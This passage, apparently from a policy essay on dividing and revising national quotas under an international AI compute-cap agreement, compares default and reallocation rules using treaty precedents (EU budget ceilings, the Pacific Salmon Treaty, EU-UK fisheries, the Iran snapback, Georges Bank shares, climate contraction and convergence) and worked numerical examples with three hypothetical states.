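| Old terms continue | States with larger shares than they could win today | Those states can stall for as long as the others stay | It stays too loose, and better algorithms loosen it further |
| All limits lapse | States that can build fastest | They can stall until expiry and order chips in the meantime | No limit remains |
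| A formula takes over | States whose shares the formula would raise | They can wait for the formula | It improves only if the formula also lowers the cap |
| Quotas shrink each year | States with unused quota | They can hold out longest | It tightens, though perhaps too slowly |
| An interim body decides | States with influence over the body | Whoever likes the interim numbers has no reason to replace them | The body can tighten it quickly, if members obey |
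| An arbitrator chooses | States whose claims fit the arbitrator's criteria | Both sides may save their concessions for the hearing | The old cap may apply until the ruling |

### Old ceilings continue in the EU budget

The EU sets spending ceilings for at least five years at a time. New ceilings need the consent of the European Parliament and, normally, every member government. If they are not ready in time, the final year's ceilings continue until the members agree, under Article 312 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016).

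This default protects the EU from a sudden halt, as old quotas protect the IMF when a review fails. Members haven't yet needed it, but they might have in late 2020, when Hungary and Poland blocked the 2021–2027 budget over a condition that tied EU money to the rule of law. Without a deal, the old ceilings would have continued, but many spending programmes had their own end dates and a new €750 billion recovery fund couldn't have started. Hungary and Poland lifted their veto in December after the other governments agreed to delay applying the condition.

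A compute agreement could copy this combination by keeping the limits in place but withholding new benefits until members settled. For example, old quotas might stay in force while members suspended chip sales except to replace worn-out chips. That would pressure A as well as B, provided A needed something from the others.

Which year's figure continues also matters. If a compute cap fell from 100 units to 80 over a ten-year term, continuing the final year's figure would keep it at 80. But for a training threshold, even the final year's figure would soon be out of date as algorithms improved.

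### What happened when the salmon limits lapsed

Pacific salmon return from the sea to spawn in the rivers where they hatched. American and Canadian boats each catch salmon returning to the other country's rivers. The Pacific Salmon Treaty of 1985 entitles each country to benefits equal to the salmon its own waters produce, but the catch limits are in separate chapters that expire. The first set expired in 1992, and the two governments didn't agree on a full replacement until 1999.

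The treaty and its joint commission stayed in force, but nothing compelled the governments to settle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pacific Salmon Treaty*, observers said the talks stalled partly because both countries could keep fishing and faced no penalty for failing to agree. The United States also struggled to form a position because Alaska, the treaty tribes, and Washington and Oregon (acting jointly) could each veto it.

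In 1994 Canada briefly charged American fishing boats $1,500 to pass through its waters (The Spokesman-Review). The worst year was 1997. *Remember the salmon war*, by the Canadian conservation group Watershed Watch, says that Alaskan fleets caught close to four times their allotment of sockeye bound for British Columbia. Canadian fishermen blockaded an Alaskan ferry in Prince Rupert for three days, and Alaska retaliated by cancelling its ferry service there (The Seattle Times, *Alaska Drops B.C. Ferry*, 1997). British Columbia's premier threatened to close a torpedo testing range used by the US Navy.

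Mediation by a New Zealand ambassador failed, and so did talks between American and Canadian fishermen. In January 1998 two envoys recommended interim shares for up to two years while the governments worked on a longer deal. The agreement of June 1999 cut the American share of Fraser River sockeye from about 26% to 16.5%, in stages. The US also put $140 million into two conservation funds, partly to compensate Canada because American fishermen would still take more than their fair share of salmon.

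Canada ended up with a larger share of the sockeye, but it is hard to credit the lapse for that, because scientific studies, worries about depleted stocks and the involvement of senior officials all helped produce the deal. The Congressional Research Service reports that the long failure to agree harmed several salmon stocks. The two governments could tolerate the stalemate because much of the harm fell on future catches. Governments might similarly tolerate a lapsed compute cap because much of the danger would fall on people with no say in the talks.

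A lapse doesn't always lead to a fight, even in the same fishery. The 1999 chapters also had end dates, and the two countries' commission recommended replacements in 2008 and 2018. The current chapters expire in 2028, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Pacific Salmon Treaty* says formal talks are expected to last until late 2027. Raincoast's *In an era of scarcity, the Pacific Salmon Treaty must strengthen conservation* (2026) warns that the two sides are now dividing a smaller total. States negotiating shares of a falling compute cap would have the same problem.

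### Scientific totals and fixed shares

The EU and UK have a much more detailed default for the fish stocks they manage together. They aim to agree on each year's total catches by 10 December. If they haven't agreed by 20 December, each must use the total that ICES advises, starting on 1 January, and may take no more than its treaty share. These limits last until the two sides agree. *Trade & Cooperation Agreement Fisheries* (Moran, 2022) sets out the calendar.

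Under this default, neither side can get a bigger share by stalling, and a deadlock can't keep last year's total in place after scientists have advised a lower one. But the default doesn't stop the two governments from agreeing to overfish by setting a total higher than scientists advise.

The treaty text published by the Council of the EU also makes an exception for "special stocks", which fall under separate guidelines and include any stock for which ICES advises no fishing at all. An automatic ban would be very hard on boats that catch the protected fish by accident while pursuing others. But a compute agreement with a similar exception would lose its automatic protection when the experts were most worried.

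The right to fish in each other's waters had a harsher default, because provisional access for most of the main stocks lasted only until 31 March. If one side then reduced access, the other could restrict access to its own waters and end preferential tariffs on fish, and an arbitration tribunal could decide whether that response was proportionate. So during a dispute the catch limits continued, but the valuable right of access ran out. The two sides have since settled access from July 2026 until June 2038, according to the Scottish Government's *European Union and the United Kingdom fisheries consultations written record 2026*. That gives fishermen more certainty, but it removes one of the main reasons to finish the yearly talks on time.

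The EU had to set catches for early 2021 before it had a deal with the UK, so ministers mostly allowed boats a quarter of their 2020 quotas for the first three months. They made exceptions for mackerel and blue whiting, which boats catch mainly at the start of the year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Agreement on fishing opportunities*. Members of a compute agreement could ration yearly FLOP in the same way, with a similar exception for training runs already under way. They couldn't ration a hardware quota this way, because developers can't install a quarter of a data centre for three months and then decide whether to build the rest.

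### Defaults that change while the talks continue

When talks stall, a formula can set the shares as well as the total. In the earlier example, an updated formula gave A, B and C 40%, 35% and 25%. If those shares applied as soon as talks failed, B and C would have little reason to negotiate, and A would have to accept a large loss or leave. A slower version would close a fifth of the remaining gap between each share and its formula value every year. A would hold 48 units after one year of deadlock and 46.4 after two, which would give it a growing reason to settle without a sudden cut.

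Shrinking quotas put pressure on every member, but not equally. Suppose each quota falls by 5% a year until the members agree. A, which uses all 50 of its units, loses chips immediately, while C, which uses only 12 of its 20, can wait ten years before switching anything off. The cuts also can't go on indefinitely. In an earlier example, A needed at least 40 units to stay in the agreement, and its quota would fall below that in the fifth year. The members could reduce C's advantage by cutting each state's actual holdings instead of its quota, but then C would have a reason to fill its quota before the talks began.

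An interim body can respond to events that no schedule covers. The two salmon envoys could only recommend temporary shares, and the governments took another year and a half to reach a deal. A compute council with the power to set interim quotas would be faster, but members would probably fight hard over who sits on it. Interim quotas can also become permanent, so the members could give them an end date and agree that nobody may cite them as a precedent, much as the UK protected its claim in the mackerel deal.

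If A and B expect an arbitrator to split the difference, each will make an extreme claim. Under final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salary disputes, the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged, so an extreme claim is likely to lose. This method works best when two parties are arguing over one number. With three states, B and C could submit a joint proposal that disadvantages A. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to let an arbitrator decide how much computing power its army can use, although it might accept arbitration over the conversion rate for a new chip.

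### When doing nothing restores the old limits

The UN Security Council's "snapback" mechanism reversed the usual default by making sanctions on Iran return if the Council deadlocked. The Council normally needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to impose sanctions. But when it lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it allowed any state in the deal to complain of serious violations. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that vote, Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran.

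Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the US. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got only four a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

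The right to complain under the snapback was due to expire on 18 October, so the Europeans had to use it before then, which left little time for diplomacy. The snapback also failed to bring about a settlement, even though Iran knew what would happen without one. Iran, Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions as invalid, and in November Iran cancelled an inspection arrangement it had made in September. A default can restore a legal obligation without anyone's consent, but it can't make objecting states enforce it.

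A compute agreement could use a snapback when it relaxes a limit. Suppose the members raise the cap from 100 units to 120 but allow any member to report a danger. After a report, the cap would return to 100 in 30 days unless the members voted to keep it at 120. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the looser limit returns after an emergency cut if no one acts.

B could abuse this power. If A had installed all 60 units of its new quota while B was using only 30 of its 36, a return to the old cap would force A to switch off 10 units and B none. The members could require the technical body to confirm the danger before the 30 days began. They would be restoring a limit on themselves, unlike the Security Council's permanent members, who restored one on Iran.

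### Separate defaults for danger and fairness

A compute agreement needs more than one default, because a delay in changing the training threshold does different harm from a delay in changing the shares. An outdated threshold could let someone train a dangerous model, so it makes sense for that limit to tighten automatically while governments argue. Members would lose some useful training if the threshold became too strict, but they could raise it later, whereas they may not get a chance to correct one that is too loose.

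Revising shares can wait longer, but they shouldn't stay frozen indefinitely, since A could then stall for decades. Moving them slowly towards a formula seems better than letting them lapse, which would reward whichever state had prepared most thoroughly for that outcome. Inspection rights should continue in every case, unlike those under New START, which ended along with its limits.

A would probably object to a default that reduced its share and ask for the old terms to continue. The members have to choose the default when they first negotiate the agreement, and A's bargaining power then depends on how well it could do without an agreement. B's best chance of a better default may be to ask for one before anyone knows which states will be behind in ten years.

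## How would the main revision rules treat the same three states?

Suppose A, B and C again hold 50, 30 and 20 of 100 units, and the updated formula gives them 40, 35 and 25. A then holds ten units more than the formula gives it, and B and C each hold five fewer. These figures are illustrative, and a real formula's results would keep changing between reviews.

### Four rules over two reviews

Fixed shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Full indexation moves all three states to the formula at the first review. Partial adjustment closes a fraction of each gap, λ, so that

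*new share* = *old share* + λ × (*formula share* − *old share*).

Growth-only realignment, the IMF's usual method, applies the formula only to new units. If the members raise the cap to 120, A gets 8 of the 20 new units, B gets 7 and C gets 5. The table lists the quotas in the order A, B, C.

| Rule | After the first review | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, cap 100 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
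| Full indexation, cap 100 | 40, 35, 25 | 40, 35, 25 |
| Partial adjustment, λ = 0.5, cap 100 | 45, 32.5, 22.5 | 42.5, 33.75, 23.75 |
| Growth-only, 20 new units at each review | 58, 37, 25 | 66, 44, 30 |

Growth-only realignment changes very little. A still holds 48.3% after the first review and 47.1% after the second. A proportional increase, like the IMF's, would have given A 60 units at the first review, only two more than it gets under the formula. Raising the cap by 20% closes only a sixth of each gap, compared with half under partial adjustment.

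Partial adjustment slows down as the gap narrows, and after four reviews A would hold 40.6%. It also lags behind a formula that keeps moving. If A's formula share falls by *d* points between reviews, A's actual share eventually settles above it by

*d* × (1 − λ) / λ.

With *d* = 2, A stays two points above the formula when λ is 0.5 and eight points above it when λ is 0.2. Members who choose a small λ to protect A also accept shares that may always be badly out of date.

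### A fishing formula that phased out history

Canada and the United States have used a similar method since 2003 for three fish stocks on Georges Bank, off New England and Nova Scotia. Gavaris, O'Brien and Mayo (2007), in *Update of Allocation Shares for Canada and the USA*, give the formula as

*share* = α × *share of past catches* + β × *share of the fish now in national waters*,

where α and β add up to 100%. In 2003 past catches had a weight of 40%. That weight fell in steps to 10% by 2010. For cod in 2008, Canada had 60% of past catches and 74% of the fish, and the weights were 20% and 80%, so its share was 12 + 59.2, or about 71%.

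With the same weights, A would start with 44% and end with 41%. It would stay one percentage point above its formula share for as long as the agreement lasted, which might be a small concession to get A to sign.

The historical figures cover only 1967 to 1994, so neither country could raise its share by fishing more afterwards. Canada landed 44% of the yellowtail flounder in 2000, but its historical share stayed at 2%. The location figures come from both governments' research vessels, and scientists smooth the results over 33 years. A compute formula would more likely depend on statistics that each government compiles about itself.

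The 90/10 weights still apply to the 2026 fishing year, according to *US-Canada Technical Science Coordination Meeting Summary* (2025). They have stayed in use even though the cod stock collapsed. The two countries' joint committee recommended a catch of 473 tonnes of cod on the eastern bank for 2026, compared with landings of 26,390 tonnes in 1982. So states can keep adjusting their shares of a shrinking total if they agree on the method beforehand.

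Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Sharing Agreement* explains that each country feared the other's fishing would undo its conservation work. Rivals in AI would have a similar reason to cooperate, but they would be dividing something far more valuable than a few hundred tonnes of cod.

### When the cap falls to 80

If better algorithms force the members to lower the cap, growth-only realignment has no increase to distribute, so the members need another rule for dividing the cut.

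| Rule | A | B | C | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shares | 40 | 24 | 16 | 10 |
| Partial adjustment, λ = 0.5 | 36 | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Full indexation | 32 | 28 | 20 | 18 |

The simplest choice is to cut every quota by a fifth, which gives the first row. Dividing the cut according to the formula would move the quotas further from their formula shares, even though the method sounds more consistent. A would lose 8 units, B 7 and C 5, leaving them with 42, 23 and 15, and A's share would rise to 52.5%.

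Under full indexation, A loses 10 of its 50 units to the lower cap and another 8 to its smaller share. B loses 6 units to the lower cap and gains 4 from its larger share, while C loses 4 and gains 4. B's government would have to defend a net cut at home even though it had won a larger share. If the cap had risen to 125 instead, A could have accepted the same realignment and kept all 50 units.

Realigning and cutting at separate reviews reduces A's largest single loss from 18 units to 10, but it wastes money elsewhere. If the members realign first, B goes from 30 units to 35 and then to 28, so it buys chips that it soon has to switch off. If they cut first, B goes from 30 to 24 and then to 28, so it switches chips off and later replaces them.

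A slower schedule would help more, because AI chips last only a few years. If A normally replaced a fifth of its chips each year, it could go from 50 units to 32 in about two years without switching off any working chips. But A would still have to accept the smaller quota. In an earlier example, the smallest quotas the three states would accept added up to 90 units, so no division of 80 would keep them all in unless the tighter cap also made membership more valuable.

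### Contraction and convergence

Climate researchers have studied how to shrink a total and change each country's share of it at the same time. The Global Commons Institute in London proposed "contraction and convergence" in the early 1990s. Global emissions would fall while each country's allowance per person moved gradually from its current level to a level equal for all countries by a set year. *Contraction of global carbon emissions*, an economic study, treats this as a compromise between dividing emissions according to current patterns and dividing them equally per person from the start.

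A simple version for compute would set each state's share in year *t* of a *T*-year transition at

(1 − *t*/*T*) × *starting share* + (*t*/*T*) × *final share*.

Suppose the shares of A, B and C moved to 40%, 35% and 25% over 20 years while the cap fell steadily from 100 to 80. A's quota would be 45.1, 40.5, 36.1 and 32 units at successive five-year reviews. A would lose the same 18 units as under immediate indexation, but never more than five between reviews. B's quota would fall gradually from 30 to 28, and C's would stay close to 20.

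In *Frameworks & Proposals*, Baer and Athanasiou (2007) describe the convergence year as an adjustable "knob", and governments would fight over it. With a constant cap of 100, A would hold an average of five units more than its formula share during the transition. That adds up to 100 extra unit-years over a 20-year transition and 200 over a 40-year one, so A would ask for the latest possible date.

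The final shares could be even harder to agree on. A ten-point gap is small compared with the gap between the US and China. Dividing by population would cut the American share from 83% to about 20%. Over 20 years, the US would have to give up more than three points every year.

*Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)* (Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss, 2006) responds to two common criticisms of contraction and convergence, that it treats newly industrialised countries like long-industrialised ones with the same emissions per person and that it gives the poorest countries more allowances than they need. Under CDC, every country has the same number of years to converge, but a developing country starts only when its emissions per person pass a set percentage of the world average.

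Such a delay would let C build its first large data centres before its quota began to tighten. But a low cap would allow only a short delay. Höhne and colleagues calculate that a loose climate target, 650 parts per million of greenhouse gases, would let developing countries wait until their emissions per person were about 50% above the world average. With a target of 550, they would have to start at roughly the average.

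Another criticism is that equal future allowances ignore what countries have already emitted. *Equal Emissions per Capita over Time* (2003) therefore proposes combining equal rights with responsibility for past emissions. B and C could make a similar argument about the models A trained before the agreement. Their case for compensation seems weaker, though, because past emissions are still warming the planet, while most of the advantage from an old training run probably disappears within a few years.

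Baer and Athanasiou also ask what happens to poor countries as the target becomes stricter. Climate Action Network (2021) put 2020 emissions at about 9 tonnes per person in developed countries and 3 to 5 tonnes in developing ones, and its target for 2050 was a world average of about 0.5 tonnes. Converging on that level would mean a cut of about 94% for developed countries and 83–90% for developing ones, so a country can win a much fairer share and still have to give up most of what it uses.

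### Adding a reserve and a limit on change

If the members hold back 5% of a cap of 100 for new entrants, as the EU did for new factories, they have 95 units to divide. Constant shares give A, B and C 47.5, 28.5 and 19 units, and full indexation gives them 38, 33.25 and 23.75. Under either rule, the reserve cuts each state's quota by 5% and doesn't change the ratios between the quotas.

Under growth-only realignment, a new reserve comes out of the same new units that B and C draw on. With a cap of 120, a 5% reserve takes 6 of the 20 new units and leaves 14 to divide by the formula. A then holds 48.8% of the allocated units, compared with 48.3% without the reserve.

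Creating the reserve during a cut would add to A's losses. With a cap of 80, full indexation and a reserve of 4 units, A's quota would fall from 50 units to 30.4. It would be easier to set up the reserve at the start, before anyone has installed the chips.

Unlike partial adjustment, a limit on change slows only large corrections. If the members use the earlier limit of three points a review and scale down all the changes together, A's share falls to 47%, 44%, 41% and then 40%. A loses less at the first review than it would under partial adjustment, and it reaches its formula share at the fourth.

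The UN's old limits on changes in members' dues would be far too strict for this purpose. A 1988 United Nations report shows that if a country paid more than 5% of the budget, its share could change at each review by at most a twentieth of that share or 0.75 percentage points, whichever was smaller. State A would need 14 reviews to lose ten points, or 42 years at the UN's three-year intervals.

According to one member of the UN's Committee on Contributions, those limits also cancelled the relief that the formula was supposed to give indebted countries. In 1997 Kazakhstan told the United Nations that its rate of 0.19% didn't reflect its capacity to pay, and supported phasing the limits out.

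The members should apply any limit to shares, not quotas. If no quota could fall by more than 10% at a review, A, B and C would keep at least 45, 27 and 18 units. These add up to 90, so the members couldn't cut the cap to 80 however dangerous AI had become.

A limit can also speed up realignment. In 2024 the Committee on Contributions considered a rule that would stop any country from paying more than 20% above its share of world income, according to the United Nations. Under a similar rule for compute, no state's share could exceed its formula share by more than 20%, so A would have to drop to 48% at once, whatever λ the members had chosen.

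### Speed and exposure to bad data

The table compares the rules without a reserve or a limit. It measures predictability by how much A's next share changes if its formula share turns out one percentage point lower than expected. For data manipulation, it assumes C overstates its economy by 15% at the first review, which raises C's formula share from 25% to 27.7%.

| | Fixed shares | Full indexation | Partial adjustment, λ = 0.5 | Growth-only, 20 new units a review |
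|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of A's gap closed after two reviews | None | All | 75% | 29% |
| Effect of a one-point surprise at the first review | None | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.17 points |
| C's gain from overstating its economy | None | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| A's largest single loss, cap not falling | None | 10 units | 5 units | None |
| A's largest single loss, cap cut to 80 | 10 units | 18 units | 14 units | 10 units, if all quotas fall by a fifth |

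A rule responds to false figures as quickly as it responds to real economic change. At the first review, partial adjustment halves the reward for cheating, but it does so by also halving the correction that B and C are owed.

An error of 15% is plausible even without cheating. Italy changed its system of national accounts in the 1980s, which raised its reported income for each year from 1977 to 1983 by about 15%, according to the same 1988 UN report. If income had determined compute quotas, other states would have wanted to know whether Italy's old or new figures were wrong.

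The rules also differ in how long a mistake lasts. Suppose auditors correct C's figures before the second review. Full indexation removes the whole gain at once. Partial adjustment leaves C about 0.7 points too high, and the excess halves at each later review. Under growth-only realignment, C keeps the extra half a unit because that rule never takes units back. Members who chose either of the last two rules could recalculate the earlier review with the correct data and deduct the difference from C's next quota.
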